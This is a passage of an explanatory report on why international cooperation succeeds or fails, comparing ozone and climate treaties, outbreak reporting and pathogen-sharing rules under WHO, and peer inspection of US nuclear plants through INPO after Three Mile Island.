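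The rival explanation is that ozone was an easier problem. If substitutes bring the cost of contributing below 0.3, a state gains by acting alone, and there is no free riding to overcome. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this case in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries cut too and about $1.4 trillion if none did. In Olson's terms, the United States was a privileged group of one. Production was also concentrated in a few chemical companies, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986, when it expected regulation at home and had good prospects of selling the replacements.

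Both explanations are partly right, but they explain different countries' behaviour. Sunstein's figures account well for the United States but not for India and China, which had growing refrigerator industries and asked for money before they would join. Substitutes also depended partly on the treaty, since companies had little reason to invest in more expensive chemicals until governments had agreed to restrict the cheap ones.

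In 2016, members extended the protocol through the Kigali Amendment, agreeing to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* finds that HFC emissions then fell sharply among participants, and attributes the drop to the protocol's design. But the amendment's trade restrictions on non-members don't begin until 2033. Countries may have cut emissions because they expected these restrictions, because of the Fund, or because substitutes for HFCs were again within reach. The drop is therefore better evidence for the Montreal package as a whole than for the trade ban alone.

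### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted binding limits that would bring their combined emissions about 5% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. Kyoto also required ratification by 55 countries, including rich countries that produced at least 55% of the rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions, before it could take effect. But a country lost nothing by staying out, and the United States never ratified. Members that missed their targets were supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but they could avoid this by not accepting targets for that period. Canada withdrew. When countries agreed on further targets in 2012, so many delayed ratification that the targets took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

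*Collective Reciprocity* explains the weakness by distinguishing two ways to punish a defector. In club reciprocity, members withhold something from the defector alone, as when members of the World Trade Organization close their markets to a country that breaks the rules. In collective reciprocity, the only punishment is to stop contributing, which hurts everyone. If one of the ten states stops contributing in order to punish a free rider, the free rider loses 0.3, but so does each of the eight innocent states. The threat is therefore weak and hard to believe, and it gets less believable as the group grows.

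The paper tests this by comparing participants' emissions with a weighted average of the emissions of similar non-participants. It finds no statistically distinguishable effect of Kyoto or the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its conclusion that neither treaty lowered emissions goes further than the test allows, because the comparison misses reductions that a treaty also causes among non-participants. For example, if a treaty encourages some countries to build solar panels and the price then falls for everyone, emissions fall outside the treaty too.

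The negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up on binding targets. Each country writes its own pledge, other countries review it, and the pledge is supposed to become more ambitious every five years. A committee looks into failures to comply but cannot punish them. In Barrett's terms this is voluntarism, which did badly in the threshold experiments.

*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale, 2018) defends the Paris approach. Hale thinks that many actors lack a reason to act on climate in the first place, and that free riding is not the main barrier. Cutting emissions often brings private benefits, such as cleaner air or new industries. Some actors value these far more than others do, and early action makes later action cheaper. In the ten-state example, a state that gets more than 0.7 in cleaner air and new jobs will contribute regardless of what the others do. If its spending lowers the cost for the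 next state, the next state may follow. Paris is meant to start and speed up this process by getting countries to take first steps, even small ones.

Some recent evidence fits Hale's account. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to know how much of this Paris caused, because governments also had industrial and energy-security reasons to subsidise renewables. Hale's mechanism is also slow and offers little to a country whose income comes from oil.

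### The gap in 2026

Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. In its October 2026 report, summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP concluded that warming will unavoidably exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. Even on the most favourable path UNEP considers possible, warming peaks at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has only an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

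That path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries' pledges, if fully met, would cut them by 11% to 15%. This would leave 2035 emissions 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above that path and 6 billion above a path that stays below 2°C, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

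| If countries ... | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| carry out their pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| also meet their longer-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

A year earlier, UNEP's *The emissions gap report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges. The new figure is worse partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement, so UNEP now counts its policies instead of its pledge. This also makes the global gap between pledges and policies look smaller, although governments have done little to close it. The United States accounted for 70% of the 2025 increase among countries whose emissions rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

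US participation has depended on who was president. The country joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UNFCCC. The United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026), lists 27 February 2027 as the date that withdrawal takes effect, so the United States is still a member. Because only UNFCCC members can belong to the Paris Agreement, a future president would have to bring the country back into the UNFCCC before it could rejoin Paris.

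André Corrêa do Lago, who presided over the 2025 climate summit, pointed out in Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) that no other country has left the Paris Agreement since the US withdrew. This is somewhat reassuring, but countries have little reason to leave an agreement that requires little of them.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to give climate treaties the penalty they lack. A group of countries would agree on a minimum price for carbon, which each could impose through a tax or a market in emission permits. Members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a charge on the carbon emitted in making each product, which is complicated to calculate and misses most of a country's emissions, because those come from things it doesn't export,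 like heating and local transport.

Nordhaus simulated the club with fifteen regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Each region joined or left in its own economic interest. With no tariff, every coalition that tried to make substantial emissions cuts collapsed. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly all the regions. But at $100, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a large coalition, because staying out saved a region more than the tariff cost it. The club therefore works best for moderate cuts, but closing the current gap requires steep ones.

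The simulations also assume that outsiders accept the tariff without retaliating. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but today's largest economies seem unlikely to agree. Retaliation matters most while the club is small. If each outsider in the ten-state example also imposes a cost of 0.15 on every member, a state needs seven fellow members, rather than five, before it gains by joining. A club of a few large economies could pass that threshold, but a club that starts smaller may lose a trade war before it gains any members.

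Poorer countries object that the club is unfair. A common carbon price takes a larger share of a poor country's income, and it ignores who emitted most of the carbon already in the atmosphere. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, reports developing countries' complaints about the European Union's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing goods such as steel and cement. This charge is milder than Nordhaus's tariff, which would fall on all of a non-member's exports. The Montreal negotiators answered a similar objection by offering poorer countries money. A climate club could do the same, but switching an energy system costs far more than replacing a refrigerant. The G7 countries founded the Climate Club in 2022 without a common carbon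 price or a tariff.

### Waiting until the last moment

Countries that will not accept penalties might still act once catastrophe is close. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) models a world in which each generation chooses its emissions, and life becomes almost unlivable if atmospheric carbon passes a certain level.

If all countries reach this brink together, they emit freely until they get there and then stop just in time, even without a treaty. The generation at the brink no longer has an incentive to free ride, because one country's excess emissions would ruin every country, including itself. But that generation and all later ones have to live in a badly damaged climate and consume much less. A treaty can slow the approach to the brink, but it may not slow it enough, because future generations take no part in the negotiations, and even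 countries that cooperate perfectly with each other will leave some of the burden to them.

The outcome is much worse if countries reach the brink at different times. A low-lying island state then faces ruin while other countries are still comfortable. The others consider only the cost of receiving its refugees, so they may let it collapse. Maggi and Staiger show that even small differences between countries can be enough to cause such a collapse. A treaty can save some of the most vulnerable countries, but not always every country that a planner who cared about future generations would save.

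These results are optimistic in one respect, because the model leaves out the problems of getting countries to join a treaty and comply with it. The last-moment rescue also requires everyone to know where the brink is. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that countries unsure of its position would keep leaving the effort to others and might cross the brink without noticing. Maggi and Staiger suggest that the move from Kyoto's binding targets to Paris's voluntary pledges may reflect a world getting close enough to the brink for coordination to suffice. The pledges of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that reading, because countries that saw the brink ahead would presumably have pledged enough to stop short of it.

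### Agreeing on the danger

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Climate negotiators have had far more scientific agreement, including decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Yet the climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without an overall agreement. The last draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that the European Union and several countries rejected the draft because it did not mention fossil fuels, while Russia and a group of Arab states opposed any explicit mention of phasing them out. Chatterjee and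 Kung blame the European Union for the collapse, and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises of money.

Agreeing that a danger existed was not enough to produce action on ozone or climate. Governments acted on ozone once cutting CFCs was affordable, staying out of the treaty was costly, and poorer countries had financial help. Climate negotiators have never had all three conditions at once. Ozone depletion was also a much cheaper problem to address, so we can't infer from that success how much a better-designed climate treaty would have achieved.

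## Reporting outbreaks and sharing pathogens

When an outbreak begins, the government of the country where it starts may be the only one that knows about it. Climate change is harder to hide, because anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air. Since 2007, binding international rules have required a government that detects an outbreak to warn other governments, but it may lose a great deal by doing so.

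### The International Health Regulations

Under the International Health Regulations, states warn each other of outbreaks through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. When the lung disease SARS appeared in 2002, the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members rewrote them in 2005 to cover anything that might become a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

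A government must notify WHO of an event if it judges that the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* give a government 24 hours to notify the organization after it assesses an event, so delaying the assessment also delays the deadline.

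WHO also looks for outbreaks itself. In an average month, according to WHO (2023), its staff scan 60,000 pieces of information, pick out about 1,000 signals and identify 35 new events. If an unofficial report suggests a possible emergency, WHO must ask the government concerned to confirm it, and that government has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. Other governments should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find infected people or contaminated goods that have crossed a border.

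If a government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the danger, WHO "should" tell other states what it knows when the risk is large enough to justify this. Before a 2024 amendment, the text said only that WHO "may" do so. Governments that report an outbreak themselves get some protection, because WHO generally keeps their information from other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease has spread internationally, or found that local control is likely to fail.

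WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the affected government and a committee of outside experts. The government can't veto the decision. If it still disagrees with the Director-General after 48 hours, the Director-General takes the question to the committee and then decides, under the procedure set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). States reported nearly 5,000 events between 2007 and 2022, but WHO declared only seven emergencies.

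The Director-General then recommends measures on matters such as travel and trade, but states are free to ignore them. WHO cannot punish a government for hiding an outbreak, or for closing its borders to a country that honestly reported one.

### What an honest warning costs

When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) uses this case to introduce a model of a government's decision to report.

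Suppose a full epidemic would cost a country 100. An outbreak has a 30% chance of becoming an epidemic if the government handles it alone, and a 10% chance if it reports the outbreak and gets help from WHO. Reporting therefore saves the country 20 on average. But if trading partners respond to the report with bans that cost the country 50, the government can expect to lose 60 by reporting and only 30 by keeping quiet. In the model, a government reports only if

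S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y,

where S is the cost of the bans, y is the cost of an epidemic, and p(0) and p(c) are the chances of an epidemic without and with help.

Trading partners may also impose restrictions on suspicion alone. In 2003, after a case of mad cow disease, US beef exports fell by 80% although no human had caught the disease. Such restrictions make governments more willing to report. If the country in the example already loses 35 in trade because its partners suspect an outbreak, reporting costs it only 15 more, which is less than the 20 it gains from WHO's help.

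Suppose also that other countries discover a hidden outbreak with probability q, too late for help to make a difference. They then impose the same bans, and the country loses a further 10 because nobody trusts its reports any more. The country's average loss from staying silent is now 30 + 60q, so reporting is better when q is greater than one half.

| Situation | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
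|---|---|---|
| No suspicion and no chance of discovery | 60 | 30 |
| Partners already impose restrictions that cost 35 | 60 | 65 |
| 50% chance of discovery | 60 | 60 |
| 80% chance of discovery | 60 | 78 |

In this model, better laboratory tests can discourage a government from reporting an outbreak. When a country has reliable tests, a report from it is more alarming and its silence is more reassuring. Its partners may therefore impose bans costing 55 instead of 50 after a report, and restrictions costing 25 instead of 35 without one. Reporting then costs the government 65 in total and silence costs 55, so it stops reporting. Malani and Laxminarayan stress that better tests can have this effect but do not always. The published version of their work, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), says that monitoring news and rumours is less likely to discourage reporting.

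The reporting penalty also discourages governments from looking for outbreaks. In the second row of the table, reporting is better than silence by only 5. If the chance of an outbreak is 10% a year, even a perfect detection system is worth 0.5 a year to the government. In the first row, the government would hide any outbreak it found, so detection is worth nothing to it.

Other countries could in principle pay for the warning. Suppose the epidemic would also cause 200 in damage abroad. Reporting lowers the epidemic's probability by 20 percentage points, so it saves other countries at least 40 on average. If they paid the reporting country 35, both sides would be better off than without the report. But each country would rather let the others pay. Malani and Laxminarayan add that aid and trade bans are not coordinated, because WHO has the medical aid while many separate governments and consumers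 decide whether to trade.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after 1988, when vaccination became mandatory for pilgrims to Mecca, especially among countries that had previously had relatively few cases. After 1996, when a scheme began supplying vaccines, reporting rose among countries that had previously reported no outbreaks.

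The first change could also mean that vaccinated pilgrims brought home less disease. The second is harder to explain that way, since more vaccine should lead to fewer cases. However, Africa also had its worst recorded meningitis epidemic in 1996, which may account for some of the new reports.

### SARS, Covid-19 and Omicron

In November 2002 health officials in Guangdong, in southern China, told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, a day after WHO had asked about rumours of a deadly disease in the province. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the disease to other countries. WHO's experts could not visit Guangdong until April. The disease, SARS, infected about 8,000 people and killed 774.

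Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) point out in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* that plans to contain a deadly influenza pandemic depend on recognising human-to-human transmission within about three weeks of the first case. China took about three months to report SARS, though the International Health Regulations did not yet require it to report the disease.

The history of SARS fits the calculation fairly well, since China disclosed more when the chance of discovery rose. After a Beijing doctor told journalists in April that hospitals were hiding cases, the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official case count from 37 to 339. But the model treats a country as a single decision-maker. In China, local officials risked their careers by reporting bad news, even though the country as a whole would have gained from an early response.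 That risk may have mattered as much as the fear of trade bans.

By the time of Covid-19, China had a legal duty to report. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission and from an online disease-monitoring service. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, about a day later than the rules allow. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence within days, but it became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. They confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January, at least six weeks after the first known patient fell ill.

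China admitted there was an outbreak but withheld the details that made it alarming. Governments can choose how much to report and when, as well as whether to report at all. A 24-hour reporting deadline works poorly against this because it is hard for outsiders to prove when officials learned something. Officials probably have the strongest incentive to delay early on, when they can still hope the problem will disappear before anyone notices.

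Earlier reporting alone would not have been enough. WHO's expert committee was divided over whether to declare an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General declared one only on 30 January. An independent panel set up by WHO later concluded that he could have done so a week earlier. It also called February a lost month, in which many governments waited to see what would happen despite the warning.

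South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within two days the United Kingdom stopped flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill at sequencing viruses. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa announced it. By mid-December the variant was spreading so widely in the United Kingdom that the government dropped its travel ban.

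The model does not clearly predict that South Africa would report the variant. WHO could do little to stop such a contagious variant, so the government had almost nothing to gain from help. With the earlier figures, silence would then have been the better choice unless the chance of discovery exceeded 83%. The chance may well have been that high, since laboratories in many countries were sequencing the virus. A simpler explanation is that South African scientists were used to publishing what they found. It is hard to tell whether the travel bans have made other governments more secretive, because withheld warnings usually leave no public record.

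### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Other countries need samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop tests and vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its viruses to WHO's laboratory network. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia's health minister objected that poor countries were giving away their viruses and would be unable to afford the vaccines made from them.

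Indonesia withheld information the whole world needed, but its complaint was reasonable. When a new influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine.

In 2011 WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker can promise, for example, to donate at least a tenth of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic, or sell it at an affordable price. Companies that use WHO's laboratory network also pay about $28 million a year, half of its running costs. The framework turned a dispute over ownership into enforceable contracts, but no influenza pandemic has tested them. It also covers only influenza, so it did not help poorer countries get Covid-19 vaccines.

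Promising a country vaccines can also make it more willing to report an outbreak. If the country in the example were certain to get a vaccine that removed the risk of an epidemic, it would lose only the 50 from trade bans by reporting. It would then report whenever the chance of discovery was above one third, instead of one half. A real vaccine takes months to arrive and removes less of the risk, so the effect would be smaller.

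### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, extending the exchange of pathogens for vaccines beyond influenza. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The agreement takes effect after 60 ratifications, but it cannot open for signature until governments agree on an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing", which will define who shares what and on what terms.

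Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported a new goal of May 2027.

Richer countries mainly want outbreaks reported and pathogens shared quickly. Many propose that a country notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, then share samples and sequences with laboratories and companies that ask for them. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the European Union worries a country might otherwise keep quiet about a dangerous pathogen because it posed no immediate risk. Richer countries also want people to be able to use the sequences anonymously. Experience supports this, since in January 2020 scientists around the world began designing vaccines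 within days of downloading the Covid-19 sequence from an open website.

Poorer countries want guarantees before they accept a duty to share. If users remain anonymous, nobody can tell which company owes vaccines in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports the concern that poorer countries would hand over their data without any assurance of getting the resulting products. They also want benefits to begin during smaller outbreaks, before a pandemic emergency. One delegate told Ramakrishnan that his or her country could not accept an obligation to share pathogens while richer countries refused this. (Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which reports largely from the developing countries' side.)

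Some poorer countries also object to the 24-hour rule. Scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it does not threaten people, and these governments want to assess the risk before notifying anyone. That is reasonable, but it would let a government delay a warning by assessing the risk slowly, as it already can under the Regulations.

Each side fears that it will make its commitment first and then not get what it was promised. A country that has published a pathogen's genetic sequence cannot take it back, but the promised vaccine may be a year away, and a rich government may keep it at home in a crisis. Rich countries fear that they will commit their companies to supplying vaccines and then wait for samples while lawyers argue over contracts. Contracts signed before any outbreak, as under the influenza framework, would partly address both fears.

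By September 2026 negotiators were close to agreeing on the steps a country would follow. It would assess and identify a pathogen, notify WHO, and share samples and sequences through designated laboratories and databases, with permanent labels so that others could trace them. The negotiators had not agreed on whether any of these steps would be compulsory.

### Countries outside the amended Regulations

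Governments finished revising the Regulations much sooner, in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which WHO can declare when a communicable disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. They also require WHO to work for fair access to vaccines and other health products, and create a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries. The amendments don't forbid travel bans like those that followed Omicron, though the Director-General can now help governments discuss the scientific case for such measures.

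The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025. They bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time, whereas the Pandemic Agreement will bind only countries that ratify it. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes, lists 184 of the 197 parties to the Regulations as bound by the amendments after Palestine joined in December 2025. The other thirteen were Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Iran, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, Slovakia and the United States. The list probably overstates the opposition, because some governments are only waiting for their parliaments to vote.

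The United States and forty other countries first proposed revising the Regulations, and the United States endorsed the result, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). In July 2025, under a new president, it rejected the amendments. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that they threatened US sovereignty and could lead to censorship, according to C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*. WHO's Director-General replied that the decision was based on inaccuracies. The text supports him on sovereignty, since WHO's recommendations remain non-binding, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* also notes.

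The United States then left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. WHO lost its largest funder and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. Leaving may not end US obligations under the older version of the Regulations, because states outside WHO, such as Liechtenstein, can also be parties. The United States has also stopped negotiating on the Pandemic Agreement. Several of the largest vaccine makers are American, and an exchange of pathogens for vaccines will be worth less to poorer countries if those companies stay out.

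### Paying for surveillance and ranking preparedness

Many countries could not report an outbreak promptly even if they wanted to. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, gives low- and middle-income countries grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and training health workers. These grants improve surveillance where it is weakest, but they are small compared with the need. The first round, in 2023, came to $338 million for 37 countries, while WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion more in international funding each year.

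In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, such grants help countries detect outbreaks but have little effect on whether they report them, because a government makes that decision after detecting an outbreak. The grants may still encourage reporting indirectly, because a better laboratory in one country can detect cases arriving from its neighbour, which makes an outbreak the neighbour hides more likely to be discovered.

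Malani and Laxminarayan also suggest that WHO could audit countries' surveillance and publish the results. Countries with a low risk of outbreaks would volunteer, because a good result would persuade trading partners to relax restrictions based on suspicion. Partners would then become more suspicious of the countries that had not volunteered, and the safer of these would ask for audits too. In theory this could continue until only the riskiest countries remained unaudited. But it works only if audits measure the real risk, and the experience of Covid-19 gives some reason to doubt that they would.

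The best-known ranking before the pandemic was the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It scored 195 countries on matters such as laboratories, emergency plans and health care. The United States and the United Kingdom ranked first and second but went on to have very high death tolls, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, and Vietnam, ranked 50th, kept deaths very low in the first year.

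Early comparisons that found more deaths in countries with higher preparedness scores were misleading. Richer countries have older populations, who are more likely to die of Covid-19, and they count deaths more completely. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators adjusted for such differences and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

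A 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues in *BMJ Global Health* was more favourable to the index. It compared total deaths with the number expected in normal times, to allow for poor counting, and adjusted for age. It found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths.

The scores therefore probably measured something useful, but they were a poor guide to how any particular country would do. They mainly recorded what a government had, such as laboratories and written plans, and could not measure whether it would use them in time or whether people would follow its advice.

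## Nuclear power operators after Three Mile Island

Since the early 1980s, US nuclear power companies have let their peers inspect and grade their plants, and their chief executives see one another's grades. The companies accepted this arrangement after the accident at Three Mile Island threatened all of them. By contrast, the World Health Organization can ask a government about a suspected outbreak but cannot inspect and grade the country's hospitals.

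### One accident, many losers

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room instruments wrongly showed the valve as closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

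The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year after the accident, so companies that had done nothing wrong also suffered. Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of the period, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament.

Suppose an accident at any nuclear plant would cost each of 26 companies 1,000, and the worst-run plant has a 2% chance of an accident each year. Inspections that halve this chance would cost 40 a year and save each company an expected 10 a year. No company would pay for them alone, but if all 26 shared the cost, each would pay about 1.50. In December 1979, US nuclear utilities set up a joint body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every US utility that was operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

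It took the Three Mile Island accident to make US nuclear power operators create a joint safety body. Cristian Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a 1975 change in US law had already obliged them to share the costs of a very large accident, but they would pay only after it happened.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Around 2010, a typical team had about twenty members, who spent two weeks at the plant and several more on analysis. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from power companies, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They examined maintenance and training, and watched crews handle simulated emergencies. The inspectors from power companies then took what they had learned back to their employers.

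INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. A plant graded 5 has to shut down. Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives every plant's grade in a private meeting, where any executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why.

INPO also collects reports of near misses and circulates the lessons without naming the plant, so a company can admit a mistake without bad publicity. But this confidentiality also keeps information from people who live near a badly run plant. The companies' shared reputation gives them a reason to hide problems as well as to fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners then pressed the two sides to settle.

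Poor grades also raise a power company's insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the power companies own, covers damage to their plants. It expects its customers to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with top grades.

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984. Some operators were sleeping on duty. The company did too little, and the plant kept running until the NRC shut it in March 1987. INPO then helped to force out the company's leaders by giving the NRC damaging information about them. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success to involved chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. He mentions the regulator only to say that INPO must be independent of it. Peach Bottom suggests that the regulator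 belongs on the list too, because more than two years of peer pressure did not fix the plant's problems.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The plants became more reliable. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants to estimate the risk of an unplanned outage. These outages usually begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91.

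The worst plants improved most. Before the accident, the riskiest plant had 2.1 times the average risk. In the last period, the riskiest plant had 1.2 times the pre-accident average. This matters more than the improvement in the average when one bad plant can ruin everyone.

It is much harder to say what caused the improvement. The NRC tightened its inspections and training requirements in the same years, and since every company joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. David and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that the plants simply improved with age. Progress usually slows after a plant's first decade, but at these plants it sped up.

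Other changes also helped. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to analyse their weaknesses systematically, and most did so by estimating the probability of each chain of failures. Plants had 12% fewer safety-related events per month after adopting this method, according to a 2019 study of more than 25,000 incident records described in UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business*. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) credits the end of the friendly political and regulatory treatment that the industry had enjoyed since 1954. In an interview with the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to power company staff.

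*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO probably did a lot to improve the worst plants, but nobody has separated its contribution from the NRC's.

Fewer outages also don't prove that a meltdown has become less likely. Before the accident, Three Mile Island's other reactor had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, even though it had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted down.

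### After Chernobyl

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for almost three days. By then a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments opened the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident for signature. Under the convention, if an accident may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, the state where it happens must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and keep supplying information that helps other countries limit the harm.

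The convention does not cover near misses like the one at Davis-Besse. The state where an accident happens judges whether the danger could cross a border, and it faces no set penalty for not reporting it. But radiation is easier to detect from abroad than a new disease, as the Swedes showed, so a government has less to gain by hiding a large nuclear accident than by hiding an outbreak.

Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its members share incident reports and host teams of foreign colleagues who review their plants. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* traces these reviews, which began in 1991, to INPO's experience. WANO also adopted INPO's confidentiality, but it cannot close a plant and has no world regulator to turn to when a member ignores its advice.

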